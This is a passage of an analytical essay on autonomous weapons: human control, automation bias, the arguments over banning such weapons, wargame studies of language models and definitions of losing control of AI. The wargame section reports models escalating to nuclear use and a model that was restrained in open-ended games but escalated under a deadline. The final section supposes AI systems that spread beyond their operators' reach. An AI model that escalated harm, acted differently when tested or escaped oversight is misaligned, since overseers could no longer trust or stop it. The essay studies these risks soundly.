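Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, philosophers at Delft University of Technology, tried to define "meaningful" more exactly in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). They drew on John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of free will, in which people are responsible for an action if it came from their own decision-making process and that process responds to reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven adapted this into two conditions for machines.

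One condition, which they call tracking, is that the system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts around it. This partly concerns what the system would do in other circumstances. If the commander would call off the attack because an ambulance had parked beside the howitzer, a drone that tracks the commander's reasons would hold off too. A drone that would strike anyway fails the condition, even if no ambulance comes and the drone destroys the right gun.

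The other condition, tracing, requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand what it can do and what effects it may have, and to recognise that others can rightly hold them to account for those effects. A conscript who received a tablet that morning probably does not meet this condition, nor does a general who signed the order without knowing how the software confuses tractors with gun carriages.

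On this account, a person can control a weapon if it reliably behaves as their reasons require, even if they neither steer nor watch it. Someone with a finger on the trigger may therefore have no real control. This explains well why the officer with 20 seconds per name looks so unsatisfactory.

The account is harder to use as a rule. The programmer, the general and the operator may have different reasons, and it isn't obvious whose the machine should follow when they conflict. A trained image recogniser also responds to patterns of pixels that usually accompany a lawful target, and testers can try only some of the situations in which following those patterns would go against the human reasons. Tracking is therefore a matter of degree, and the two philosophers do not say how much is enough. A simple weapon does, however, track human reasons better in a place where few reasons to hold fire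 are likely to arise.

### Control through limits

According to the United Nations transcript, the ICRC's delegate argued in September 2026 that the law of war requires people to control a weapon's effects in a specific attack, but not necessarily to control the weapon directly. A commander can exercise much of the required control before launch by restricting what the weapon may attack, for how long, over what area and in what situations.

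The restriction to targets that are military by nature has the clearest rationale. ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) points out that a bus is a lawful target while it carries troops, but may be carrying schoolchildren again by the time the weapon arrives. A tank is far less likely to become a civilian object. The ICRC proposes a ban on weapons that target people partly because a fighter who surrenders or falls wounded is no longer a lawful target.

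Limits on area and duration reduce the number of chances for a mistake. If, for example, about one civilian vehicle an hour in every ten square kilometres looked enough like a howitzer to be misidentified as one, a five-hour search of 100 square kilometres would produce about 50 chances for a wrong strike. A one-hour search of ten square kilometres would produce one. What the commander knew at launch is also more likely to still be true during a short search. The ICRC's limit on situations goes furthest, since it would confine some weapons to places where there are no civilians.

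Singapore's delegate objected to a stricter proposal, that people should be able to give effect to their judgment throughout a weapon's operation, because nobody can intervene meaningfully when a missile is seconds away. A ship's anti-missile gun still does well under the Red Cross approach, since it attacks missiles in a small volume of sky, usually far from civilians.

The limits are practical because a commander can write them into an order and an investigator can check them afterwards. Their weakness is that nobody has quantified them. The ICRC itself pointed out that the draft set no maximum area or time and that some provisions only required users to be able to impose limits. The ICRC regarded the measures as a minimum for every autonomous weapon. Canada's delegate said they were neither existing obligations nor cumulative.

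### Is it enough for a person to approve each strike?

The most familiar safeguard is a human "in the loop", a person who must approve every attack. Its value depends on how often that person catches the computer's mistakes, which depends partly on how much time they have to review each attack.

Suppose one operator reviews targets that software recommends. The number of wrong strikes is the number of recommendations, times the share that are wrong, times the share of those errors that the operator misses. The figures below are illustrative.

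| | Fast queue | Better software, more trusting operator | Slow queue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendations per hour | 120 | 120 | 12 |
| Time for each | 30 seconds | 30 seconds | 5 minutes |
| Recommendations that are wrong | 10% | 5% | 10% |
| Errors the operator catches | 50% | 20% | 90% |
| Wrong strikes approved per hour | 6 | 4.8 | 0.12 |
| Wrong strikes in an eight-hour shift | 48 | about 38 | about 1 |

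In the fast queue, a person approves every strike, but 48 wrong ones get through per shift. The slow queue has a tenth as many recommendations and lets through only a fiftieth as many wrong strikes, because the operator also has time to check. In the middle column, the software makes half as many errors, but wrong strikes fall by only a fifth because the operator has come to rely on it. If the operator stopped checking altogether, the better software would not reduce wrong strikes below the fast queue's 48.

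Some evidence supports the assumption that people check good software less carefully. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a research review which found that people made more errors from relying too much on a system when it was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Outsiders know least about how often operators catch the software's errors, and this figure matters most to the claim that a human is in charge.

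### Evidence on automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine more than its reliability warrants. It can lead people to follow wrong advice, or to miss a problem because the machine gave no alarm. The opposite failing is algorithm aversion, in which people reject a machine's advice despite having good evidence that it is reliable.

The most cited military examples are two accidents with Patriot air defence missiles during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. On 23 March a Patriot crew shot down a British Tornado jet returning to Kuwait, killing both airmen. The battery's software had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars, and the system that identifies friendly aircraft had failed to recognise it. The crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire, and they chose to. Britain's Ministry of Defence found that their training had taught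 them to react quickly and trust the system, and that the software would probably have reclassified the jet if they had waited. In the second accident, ten days later, a Patriot shot down the US Navy jet described in the previous section, killing its pilot.

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) describes the two accidents as a "complicated cascade of simultaneous human and machine failures", made easier by a practice of defaulting to the automated settings. The shootdowns are therefore ambiguous evidence of automation bias, since a crew with only a minute to decide and a broken identification system might have fired without any computer advice. But the Tornado case shows that a human decision to fire is a weak safeguard when the person deciding sees the situation only through the system they are supposed to check.

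Experiments can separate the causes better. Horowitz and Kahn surveyed 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries including the United States, Russia and China. Participants used features such as wing and tail shape to judge whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's. After five practice rounds they faced ten aircraft, with seven or ten seconds for each and some features hidden. In most rounds they then received advice and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice came from an AI or a human analyst, whether the adviser had been extensively tested, and whether the advice was right.

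Participants changed their answer in 23% of the rounds in which they could. With AI advice, the predicted rate was 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% for those with a moderate amount, and 16% for those with the most. Some familiarity with AI seems to make people more willing to defer to it, while greater familiarity makes them less willing. These differences are modest, and changing an answer is sensible when the advice is right, so the results measure reliance more directly than bias. The participants were also civilians answering a survey, with no lives at stake.

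Kahn and colleagues later gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 civilians from the earlier sample who were 25 or younger and had been to university. In the easier rounds with AI advice, where the visible features were enough to check it, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of trials, and the civilians in 9.0%. Those percentages include trials in which the advice was right. For wrong advice alone, the predicted rates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for civilians, after adjusting for factors such as age, AI background and practice scores.

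Both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, so under-use of the AI was more common than over-use. Kahn and colleagues show that under-use can also be deadly with the example of the cruiser USS *Vincennes*, whose crew rejected correct output from their combat system in 1988 and shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people.

### Can training and design fix it?

Supporters of military AI reply that automation bias can be managed through training and design. Their best evidence comes from the cadets, who take courses on working with AI. The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for one still in testing, while the young civilians hardly distinguished between the two. Nearly 60 countries have endorsed a political declaration on military AI that urges states to reduce the bias by training the people who use such systems.

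The experiment cannot prove that training made the difference. The cadets were already better at the task, scoring 77% in practice compared with 52% for the civilians. They also took the survey in 2025, three years after the civilians, when many more people had used AI. They judged only ten aircraft each in about 12 minutes, which provides little evidence of how they would perform in the eighth hour of a shift.

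Every participant in the experiment identified the aircraft before seeing the advice, which may matter as much as who took part. An officer who opens a list of recommended targets sees the computer's answer first and has no judgment of their own to compare it with. Kahn and colleagues note that the most effective designs make users engage critically with the output and verify it independently. Asking operators to commit to an answer first is one way to do that. Just Security warns of interfaces that hide uncertainty or restrict the override, making intervention "more symbolic than substantive".

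Even an operator with good habits will approve some wrong strikes when recommendations arrive quickly. If the operator in the first column of the worked example accepted wrong advice only 8.3% of the time, the cadets' rate, he or she would still approve about one wrong strike an hour. Independent checking also takes time, and commanders decide how much time operators get. Kahn and colleagues doubt the reports that users of Israel's Lavender system had only seconds per target, and attribute the results to the confidence levels that commanders accepted. If they are right, retraining the operators would not have helped much. Commanders who wanted five minutes of checking for each of 120 recommendations an hour would need ten operators instead of one, or a much shorter list.

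## The arguments for and against banning autonomous weapons

Most campaigners for human control of weapons want a treaty banning those that operate without it. Their main arguments concern the law of war, responsibility, dignity, escalation and the spread of cheap weapons. These arguments do not all support the same ban. For example, better technology might one day resolve the legal concerns, but the argument from dignity would apply even to a machine that never made a mistake.

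### Can a machine obey the law of war?

The legal argument runs as follows:

1. An attack is lawful only if it meets the duties of distinction, proportionality and precautions.
2. Doing this requires judgment about what people intend and what a target is worth.
3. Machines that select their own targets lack that judgment.
4. Their attacks will therefore often be unlawful, so states should ban them.

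*Discussing Killer Robots at the Human Right Council* (2014), from the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom, reports that specialists in robotics, law and philosophy at a UN meeting in May 2014 doubted that machines would ever have such judgment. The third premise is therefore a forecast about technology, and forecasts of what computers will never do have often been wrong. Image recognition has improved enormously since 2014.

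The argument also has a legal gap. The law places its duties on the people who plan and carry out attacks, so a machine may not need judgment if its commander has already exercised it. For example, a captain can establish that there are no civilians in a stretch of sea before sending a missile to search it for enemy warships.

Supporters of a ban can reply that the captain is an easy case. A model can learn to recognise a howitzer from thousands of labelled pictures, but a person's status in war often depends on what he is doing. Whether a wounded man is a lawful target may depend on whether he is crawling towards his rifle or away from it. There are few recordings of real surrenders to train a model on, and an enemy who knew how the software recognised a surrender could fake one.

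Proportionality is even harder, because there is no agreed answer that developers could train a system to give. Someone would have to decide in advance how many civilian deaths are acceptable to destroy a bridge, for example.

The legal argument is therefore strong against weapons that seek out and attack people in towns, but weak against weapons that attack ships or missiles far from civilians. It supports strict limits on where armies may use autonomous weapons and what they may attack with them. To justify a complete ban, campaigners need a further argument, for example that armies would not respect these limits once they had the weapons.

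### Who would be to blame?

The best-known version of the responsibility argument comes from the Australian philosopher Robert Sparrow. His paper *Killer Robots* (2007) imagines an autonomous aircraft that bombs a column of soldiers who have laid down their weapons and clearly want to surrender. The aircraft has not malfunctioned. It bombs them for a reason, perhaps that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge, and Sparrow asks whom we should put on trial when a machine does it.

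1. It is wrong to fight with a weapon if, typically, nobody can justly be held responsible for the deaths it causes.
2. The programmers are not responsible if they warned the army of the risk, or if the machine learned to act in ways they could neither predict nor control.
3. The commander is not responsible for a choice that the machine made.
4. The machine is not responsible, because holding it responsible would require punishing it, and a machine that cannot suffer cannot be punished.
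5. It is therefore wrong to fight with machines that really choose their own targets.

Sparrow defended the first premise as the least respect we owe an enemy. He argued that the relatives of the dead are entitled to know who killed them and why. He compared autonomous weapons to child soldiers. A commander does not fully control child soldiers, because they choose whom to shoot, but they are too young to bear the blame. He did not extend the argument to the homing weapons of his day, which he thought morally similar to artillery that sometimes misses.

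Critics have focused on the commander. Under the doctrine of command responsibility, officers are criminally liable if they knew or should have known that their subordinates were about to commit crimes and did not try to stop them. By analogy, they argue, an officer who launches a drone knowing that it cannot recognise a surrender should answer for the result. *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap*, from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, makes the related point that courts have long dealt with people who direct others to do harm, and have several doctrines for such cases.

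*No Such Thing as Killer Robots* (2017) argues that Sparrow's case requires a weapon that makes genuine decisions but is not morally responsible for them, and that this combination is incoherent. If the objection is right, what looks like the weapon's decision is the work of the people who designed and launched it, and they can be blamed in the ordinary way.

Sparrow had already considered holding the commander responsible. He replied that someone would then always be held responsible, but sometimes unfairly, since the officer may go to prison for something he or she could not control. The same objection applies to the proposal that a senior person should accept responsibility, before a weapon is used, for everything it does. The doctrine of command responsibility also fits poorly, because it presupposes that a subordinate has committed a crime, which a machine cannot do. Its test of what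 an officer "should have known" is least useful when the weapon is new and little is known about it.

State liability avoids the problem of unfairness. A state must already pay compensation when its armed forces break the law of war, whether or not a court convicts anyone. Applied to autonomous weapons, this rule would help the victims' families and give governments a financial reason to test their software. But it would not give the families a person who answers for the death, which Sparrow thinks they are owed.

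Like Sparrow, the philosophers Simpson and Müller (2016) use just war theory in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, but they deny that responsibility is the crucial question. They ask instead whether the weapons distribute the risks of war fairly, and conclude that using them can be permissible.

Sparrow's argument becomes stronger as weapons become less predictable. It is hard to answer when the weapon is a machine that rewrites its own aims in the field. When the weapon is a drone that spends an hour looking for howitzers in a ten-kilometre square, the argument mostly supports a modest rule that the army must name, before every launch, an officer who understands the weapon and accepts responsibility for it.

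### Does it matter to the victim?

The argument from dignity does not depend on errors at all. It grants that the machine may hit only lawful targets and still objects.

1. Killing a person is compatible with human dignity only if someone who understands what it means to take a life has decided that this person may die.
2. A machine does not understand what it means to take a life.
3. When an autonomous weapon selects a person, nobody with that understanding has made the decision.
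4. The weapon therefore wrongs the people it kills, even enemy soldiers in the middle of a battle.

Heyns expressed the idea when he told the Human Rights Council that machines "lack morality and mortality", as quoted in JURIST's *UN rights expert calls for ban on lethal autonomous robotics* (2013). The philosopher Peter Asaro had argued in 2012 that humans cannot delegate the authority to kill to an automatic process, much as a court cannot delegate a verdict to one. Human Rights Watch's *Shaking the Foundations* then linked the argument to human rights law, in which dignity is an underlying principle.

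The first premise may condemn far too much, including ordinary artillery fire. A crew that shells a wood at night does not know who is in it, and nobody has decided that any particular soldier there should die. In 2016 the German philosopher Dieter Birnbacher argued similarly that autonomous weapons are no worse for human dignity than other weapons that expose people to the same fear and suffering. It is also hard to believe that victims would rather be killed by a frightened conscript than by a machine. If autonomous weapons killed fewer civilians, banning them on grounds of dignity would mean letting more civilians die so that humans did the killing.

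Defenders answer that the gunner still judged that there were soldiers in the wood and that killing them was justified. An autonomous weapon sorts individuals by appearance or movement and kills those who match a target profile. Asaro's comparison with a court supports this answer. Most people would object to a computer that sentenced defendants to death even if it made fewer mistakes than juries, so it is not absurd to care about how a decision is made as well as how it turns out.

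But the commander who launches an autonomous weapon has also judged who is in the area, so the difference from the gunner is one of degree. It is smallest when the area is small and the commander knows it well. Whether the remaining difference justifies banning a weapon that would save lives is a moral question that no experiment can settle. Because the argument concerns the dignity of people, it supports banning weapons that target them, as the Red Cross proposes, but gives little reason to ban a gun that shoots down missiles.

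### Could machines start a war by accident?

The American defence analyst Paul Scharre, who appeared earlier as an author of Pentagon policy, is also known for the warning that Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, summarises as the risk "when algorithmic speed outpaces human deliberation". The argument can be set out like this:

1. Rival armies will deploy autonomous systems that react to each other, and neither will show the other its software.
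2. Nobody can therefore test beforehand how the systems will interact.
3. Some interactions will produce attacks that neither government wanted, faster than people can stop them.
4. Autonomous weapons could therefore start a war or widen one.

Scharre's favourite comparison is with stock markets, where trading programs have interacted this way for years. On 6 May 2010 the Dow Jones index fell by about 9% and recovered most of the loss within about half an hour. Exchanges now halt trading automatically when prices fall too fast. Two armies have no similar authority above them to stop the fighting, and losses such as a sunk ship cannot be quickly reversed.

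Governments could, however, limit the danger without a ban. The third premise depends on their letting machines fire first, or fire back without limit, during a tense peace. An admiral can restrict a ship's automatic gun to incoming missiles, not their launcher, and require a person's approval for anything further. The gun then acts in seconds, but going from defending a ship to attacking a country remains slow because a person must approve it.

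The reply is that such restraint may not last. Sparrow argued in 2007 that weapons needing human oversight would be at a disadvantage against weapons without it, so once one country deployed fully autonomous weapons, all others would have a powerful incentive to follow. For example, an admiral who expects enemy machines to fire within two seconds will not want to wait two minutes for a person to approve a response.

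History gives some support for keeping slow human checks. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported five incoming American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. A speaker on a Lawfare podcast describes several Cold War near misses in which automated systems failed and people prevented disaster by pausing to reconsider. But people remember the cases in which a human was right, and the shooting down of an Iranian airliner by USS *Vincennes* shows that the machine is sometimes right when the humans are wrong.

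### What happens when AI models play at war

No one has observed a war between autonomous systems, so researchers have put language models in charge of imaginary countries. These experiments differ from Scharre's scenario because the models choose policies, as a president would, rather than targets, as a drone would. The results therefore bear mainly on whether governments should let AI advise or replace decision-makers in a crisis, and only indirectly on whether to ban autonomous weapons.

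#### The first large study

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) simulated eight invented countries, all run by the same model. On each of 14 days, every country could send messages and take up to three of 27 actions, ranging from diplomatic visits to a full nuclear attack. Another model, GPT-3.5, then described the consequences. The researchers ran the simulation ten times for each of five models in each of three situations: a neutral start, a recent invasion and a recent cyberattack.

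The researchers scored each action by severity, from −2 for de-escalation to 28 for violence and 60 for nuclear use. In the neutral situation, GPT-3.5's average score rose 156%, from 10.15 to 26.02. (The paper incorrectly gives the increase as 256%.) No model's score fell by a statistically significant amount in any situation, and all the models tended to build up their armed forces. Scores sometimes jumped by more than half in a single turn, with no pattern the researchers could predict.

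Nuclear attacks made up about 0.2% of GPT-3.5's actions in the neutral situation, and GPT-4 and Claude 2 never launched any. A version of GPT-4 without the usual training in following instructions and avoiding harm was far more violent, and about 7% of its actions were nuclear attacks. It once explained a nuclear attack with "We have it! Let's use it." Companies do not normally sell models in that state, so this result is better evidence of the value of the training than of how a model bought by an army would behave.

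All these models are now obsolete, but the study established a method. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025), for example, built on it to examine legal risk and harm to civilians, using newer models and scenarios meant to resemble plausible future conflicts.

The study also had no human players. *Human vs. Machine* (2024), by Max Lamparth and colleagues, compared how 214 national security experts and teams simulated by AI models responded to a fictional crisis between the United States and China. Their responses agreed considerably at a high level but differed significantly in particular actions. The models also played in much the same way whatever characters the researchers assigned to the simulated players, including pacifists and aggressive sociopaths, so a general would learn very little from such a game about how a cautious enemy differs from a reckless one.

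#### Nuclear weapons in 20 games out of 21

Kenneth Payne of King's College London used the much newer models GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each played six games against each of the others and one against itself, 21 games in all. In each game, the models led two fictional nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union in the early Cold War. Every turn, each side assessed the situation, predicted its rival's move, announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 options ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

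In 95% of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are smaller and meant for the battlefield. In 76%, at least one side threatened a strategic strike, meaning one against the enemy's homeland. Full nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and in the other two cases GPT-5.2 chose a less severe action that a random "accident" built into the game escalated to full nuclear war. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when losing.

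For people who test models, the most useful result is that GPT-5.2 behaved differently under a deadline. It was restrained in games with no announced time limit and lost all of them. With a deadline, it won 75% of its games and used tactical nuclear weapons in every one. A tester who had tried only the open-ended games would have called the model safe. However, the games with deadlines also had different crisis stories, so Payne could not fully separate the effects of the two.

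The game's rules make the 95% figure much less alarming. After each turn, the side that had chosen the more escalatory action generally gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two choices, and a large enough lead won the game. The models had access to the earlier moves and their results, so they could learn that escalation worked. No real lives were at stake, and a human who treated it as a board game might well have played the same way. Payne acknowledges that 21 games are too few for statistical confidence in every finding.

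#### Is it the model or the game?

In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026), two analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, describe a simulated border crisis between two nuclear states, Red and Blue. The AI players set their own aims and wrote their moves freely instead of picking from a menu. They carried out nuclear demonstrations but avoided war, and they avoided it again when the analysts gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons. When the analysts then told Red to settle the dispute on its own terms, the players began using nuclear weapons.

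League and Dawson suggest that the escalation in earlier studies may come from the game's goals rather than from the models. They ran each version only a few times and say they cannot tell which feature mattered. They propose a few hundred runs with one unchanging model, varying the goals and the menu separately. Repeating a badly designed game would not help, because every run would be biased in the same way.

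*I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026) offers a different explanation. It points out that the classic books on nuclear strategy are mostly about threats and resolve, and that governments publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons because deterrence depends on it. A model trained on these texts gets much more material about escalating than about accepting defeat. This explanation is plausible and compatible with League and Dawson's result, since a model might learn aggressive strategies but follow them only when told to win.

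The largest study, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), avoids some of these problems by using single questions. Its 151 scenarios, half of them about crises between states, vary which real country the model is advising. Eight models from American and Chinese developers answered each version five times, giving about 380,000 answers. In the crises, every model recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2% of its answers, but recommended threatening to use them in 8% to 22%, depending on the model.

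Part of the gap between 2% and Payne's 95% arises because the first is a share of answers and the second is a share of games. Payne's games averaged about 31 choices each. If players used a nuclear weapon at random in 2% of their choices, nearly half of the games would include at least one use. The rest of the gap presumably comes from differences in the rules and models, and from the pressure of a continuing contest.

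The benchmark also measured how stable the advice was. All five answers to the same crisis question agreed only 43% of the time, and for 24% of the questions a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Models chose a nuclear threat or strike in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States, which may partly reflect real differences in doctrine. There was no human comparison group, and experts might disagree with each other just as much, but an adviser who changes his mind about nuclear threats when asked the same question again is a poor adviser, whatever the right answer is.

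Other simulations have produced calmer results. *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, published by the London defence think tank RUSI, found that nuclear use in the AI games was usually limited and that the most common outcomes were stalemates, pauses and bargaining. The frequency of nuclear use therefore varies so much with a game's design that no figure from these games can be used to estimate the risk of a real war.

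The games are better at exposing faults in a particular model. If a model launches a nuclear attack in a game, an army has a reason not to trust it with a similar task. A peaceful result is only weak reassurance, as GPT-5.2's change under a deadline shows. Matlin (2026) similarly argues in *Position* that such games should serve as stress tests for AI advisers and should not inform military plans without a documented case that they are safe to rely on. In *Don't Hold Your Breath on AI-Driven Wargaming*, Cohen (2026) questions their use for predicting what presidents and generals would do, doubting that even a model that imitated human decisions well could capture how odd people are.

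### Cheap weapons in many hands

The argument from spread is associated with Stuart Russell, the professor of AI who helped launch the 2015 open letter. In 2017 he and the Future of Life Institute released a short film, *Slaughterbots*, in which swarms of palm-sized drones with explosive charges murder students and politicians. His reasoning is mostly about numbers:

1. A weapon that needs an operator can kill only as many people as there are operators to direct it.
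2. Autonomous weapons remove that limit, so a few people could launch thousands.
3. If armies mass-produce small autonomous weapons, the weapons will become cheap and reach terrorists and dictators.
4. A ban would prevent the mass production.
5. States should therefore ban them.

The second premise is the most important. A group that wanted to attack with 10,000 piloted drones would need thousands of trained people who could all keep a secret, while an autonomous attack might need only ten people and a warehouse. Russell therefore classes such swarms as weapons of mass destruction, and warns that they could also select victims by age, sex or ethnic group.

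It is much less certain that a ban would help. In 2017, Scharre criticised the film, arguing that terrorists could already build crude versions of its weapons from commercial drones, that a treaty would not stop them, and that defences as simple as netting would blunt an attack. His first point has grown stronger since then, as Ukraine and Russia now make millions of small attack drones using cameras, motors and chips from ordinary electronics. A treaty signed today could restrict only the software that selects targets, which is easy to copy.

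Russell's side can point to chemical weapons. Their recipes are public too, but a treaty has almost eliminated large national stockpiles. The Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo, which was rich and employed trained chemists, killed 13 people when it released sarin gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995. A group that has to make its own weapons usually does far less damage than one that can steal or buy military ones. The comparison is imperfect, since sarin, unlike drones, is difficult to make safely in bulk. But it suggests that a treaty can be useful without stopping every terrorist, if it keeps ready-made swarms of person-hunting drones off the market.

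### Could machines fight more humanely?

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, makes the most direct case against a ban. He thinks autonomous weapons could save civilians.

1. Soldiers commit many crimes and errors out of fear, anger, revenge or exhaustion.
2. A machine has none of these, and because it need not protect itself it can wait until it is sure.
3. Engineers can program the law of war into a machine so that it refuses unlawful attacks.
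4. Such machines could therefore follow the law better than soldiers do, and it would be wrong to ban them.

The first premise is well supported. Arkin cited a US Army survey of troops in Iraq in 2006, in which about 10% admitted to hitting civilians or damaging their property unnecessarily. The true rate was probably higher, since troops were reporting their own misconduct. Only 47% of soldiers and 38% of Marines agreed that non-combatants should be treated with dignity and respect.

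The argument depends most on its third premise, which has the least evidence. Arkin designed an "ethical governor", software that checks each proposed attack against a list of rules and blocks it if it breaks one. He demonstrated it in computer simulations. The governor can apply a rule such as "do not fire near a hospital" perfectly, but it relies on another program to locate the hospital. If that program labels an ambulance as a troop carrier, the governor will approve the attack. The argument therefore still depends on accurate recognition, which rules alone cannot provide.

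An error in an autonomous weapon can also spread further than a soldier's mistake. If one soldier in a hundred mistakes a farmer's hoe for a rifle, the other 99 may hold their fire, but if a software update causes that mistake, every copy of the weapon makes it on the same day. Machines also lack pity as well as anger, so a dictator's drones would fire on civilians if programmed to, whereas soldiers have sometimes refused.

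Arkin answers that the weapons should be compared with real soldiers, not ideal ones. This is fair, and it means that tests could help settle the question. Armies could compare machines and trained soldiers on the same staged encounters, including faked surrenders and civilians carrying tools. Until they publish such results, Arkin's claim is a reasonable hope. He has supported a moratorium until the weapons can meet that standard, which puts him closer to Heyns than to the armies that quote him.

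### Saving soldiers' lives

A simpler argument for autonomous weapons concerns the army's own people.

1. Governments owe it to their soldiers not to expose them to avoidable danger.
2. Machines can take over some of the most dangerous tasks.
3. Banning autonomous weapons would send people back to those tasks.
4. Governments should therefore not ban them.

Nobody seriously disputes the first two premises. The third is incomplete because remote control already keeps the pilot out of the aircraft, so what matters is how many more lives autonomy would save. It would probably save some. In Ukraine, drone pilots often work within a few kilometres of the front, and the enemy hunts them by tracing their radio signals. The crew of a weapon that needs no pilot after launch can leave at once.

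A government that expects to lose few soldiers because it uses autonomous weapons may go to war more readily, and the danger its soldiers avoid may fall on civilians instead. Simpson and Müller ask whether the risk is distributed fairly. A weapon that protects one soldier by killing three more bystanders shifts the risk onto people who never agreed to bear it, but one that protects the soldier and is also more accurate than the artillery it replaces harms nobody unfairly.

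### Jamming and speed

Armies also have a practical reason for wanting weapons that work without an operator:

1. An enemy can jam or destroy the link between a weapon and its operator.
2. Some attacks leave less time than a person needs to react.
3. A weapon that depends on a person will therefore fail in exactly the battles that matter most.
4. A country that gave up autonomous weapons would lose to one that did not.

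Sparrow opposed autonomous weapons but accepted the first three points in 2007, years before the war in Ukraine made them familiar. He expected the communications network to be an early target and air combat to become too fast for people.

The argument that jamming makes autonomous weapons necessary is weaker than it seems, because campaigners do not want to ban most of the technology needed to overcome jamming. Under the American definition, a drone that finishes its pilot's attack after being jammed is only semi-autonomous. Both sides in Ukraine also fly drones controlled through a thin optical cable, which jammers cannot affect. A gun that shoots down missiles in seconds targets objects rather than people, and both the Red Cross and many campaigners would regulate it instead of banning it.

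Autonomy has real military value in the remaining case, a long-range weapon that must find a mobile target, such as a rocket launcher that drives away after firing. By the time the weapon arrives, the position the pilot marked is out of date, and a cable can't reach that far. A complete ban would give up this capability. The final step in the argument, about losing to a rival, can also support a ban. If every country would build the weapons only because others might, all of them could gain from an agreement not to build them, provided they could trust each other to keep it.

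### Could anyone check?

That condition leads to what may be the most serious practical objection.

1. A state will give up a useful weapon only if it can tell whether its rivals have done so too.
2. Inspectors cannot reliably tell a permitted drone from a forbidden one, because the two may differ only in software.
3. States will therefore refuse a ban, or the honest ones will disarm while others cheat.

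Past arms control treaties have had mixed results. Inspectors under the chemical weapons treaty visit factories, and by 2023 they had confirmed the destruction of all declared stockpiles, but they had physical stocks to count. The 1972 treaty on biological weapons has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union signed it and then secretly ran an enormous germ weapons programme. The ban on blinding lasers has no inspectors either, but armies have largely kept to it, probably because they never thought the weapons very valuable. The first premise is therefore too strong as a general rule, but it may well hold for autonomous weapons, which armies value highly.

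In 2013, the physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed a partial remedy. Each weapon would keep a sealed electronic record of the sensor data and of the person who ordered the attack. The army would keep the record secret but publish a short code computed from it, which would no longer match if anybody altered the record. After a suspicious attack, investigators could ask for the record and check it against the code. This would make it harder to claim falsely that a person had ordered the attack. The scheme would not reveal a secret stockpile, and a government at war might refuse to hand the record over.

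Some bans on autonomous weapons would be easier to verify than others. A treaty against large swarms that hunt people could rely partly on evidence visible from the outside. A drone with no radio, cable or other link cannot take orders after launch, whatever its software, and it is hard to argue that a dozen operators control an attack by thousands of drones. If a treaty instead forbade any weapon from selecting a target by itself, inspectors would need to read the weapons' code, which armies are unlikely to show them.

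The French scholar Jean-Baptiste Jeangène Vilmer, quoted by the philosopher Paul Dumouchel, objected that trying to ban a weapon that did not yet exist, on the basis of an unproven risk, was "by definition doomed to failure". The pre-emptive ban on blinding lasers is a counterexample. The objection is also out of date, because weapons that can select their own targets are now in service, and a ban is harder to verify once armies own them.

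## What loss of control over an AI system means

People who warn of "loss of control" over AI usually mean control over the AI system itself, rather than the human control over attacks that a treaty on autonomous weapons would protect. Scientists, European officials and American lawmakers define loss of control differently, so the same incident can count under one definition but not another.

The word "control" is itself ambiguous. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) draws on four types of control that the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy distinguished in 2020, using the example of a self-driving car. Under explicit control, the car brakes as soon as the passenger tells it to stop, even in the middle of a motorway. Under implicit control, it responds to the same order by pulling over at the first safe place. Under aligned control,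 its software infers that the passenger probably needs a toilet, and it drives to a rest stop. Under delegated control, the passenger gives no order, and the car stops at a gym because its software has calculated that exercise would do the passenger good. The passenger decides less with each successive type, and may be happy with that. The official definitions of loss of control mostly concern the more basic question of whether anyone can still stop the system.

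### The official definitions

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the science for governments, was written by about 100 experts and chaired by Yoshua Bengio. It defines loss of control as a situation in which at least one general-purpose AI system is running "outside of anyone's control" and regaining control would be impossible or extremely costly. The previous edition, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), instead required "no clear path to regaining control". That edition defined control as the ability to oversee a system and to adjust or halt it if it behaves in unwanted ways.

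The 2026 wording changes whether some cases count as loss of control. Suppose a runaway system has spread to thousands of rented computers, and governments could remove it by closing the main cloud companies for a week. The 2025 wording may not apply, because there is a clear path to regaining control, but the 2026 wording does, because that path is extremely costly. Now suppose operators spend a morning unable to stop a system, until someone finds that changing one password stops it. They had no clear path to regaining control that morning, but regaining it turned out to be easy. The 2025 wording depends on what people know at the time, while the 2026 wording depends on how costly recovery would be, which they may only learn afterwards.

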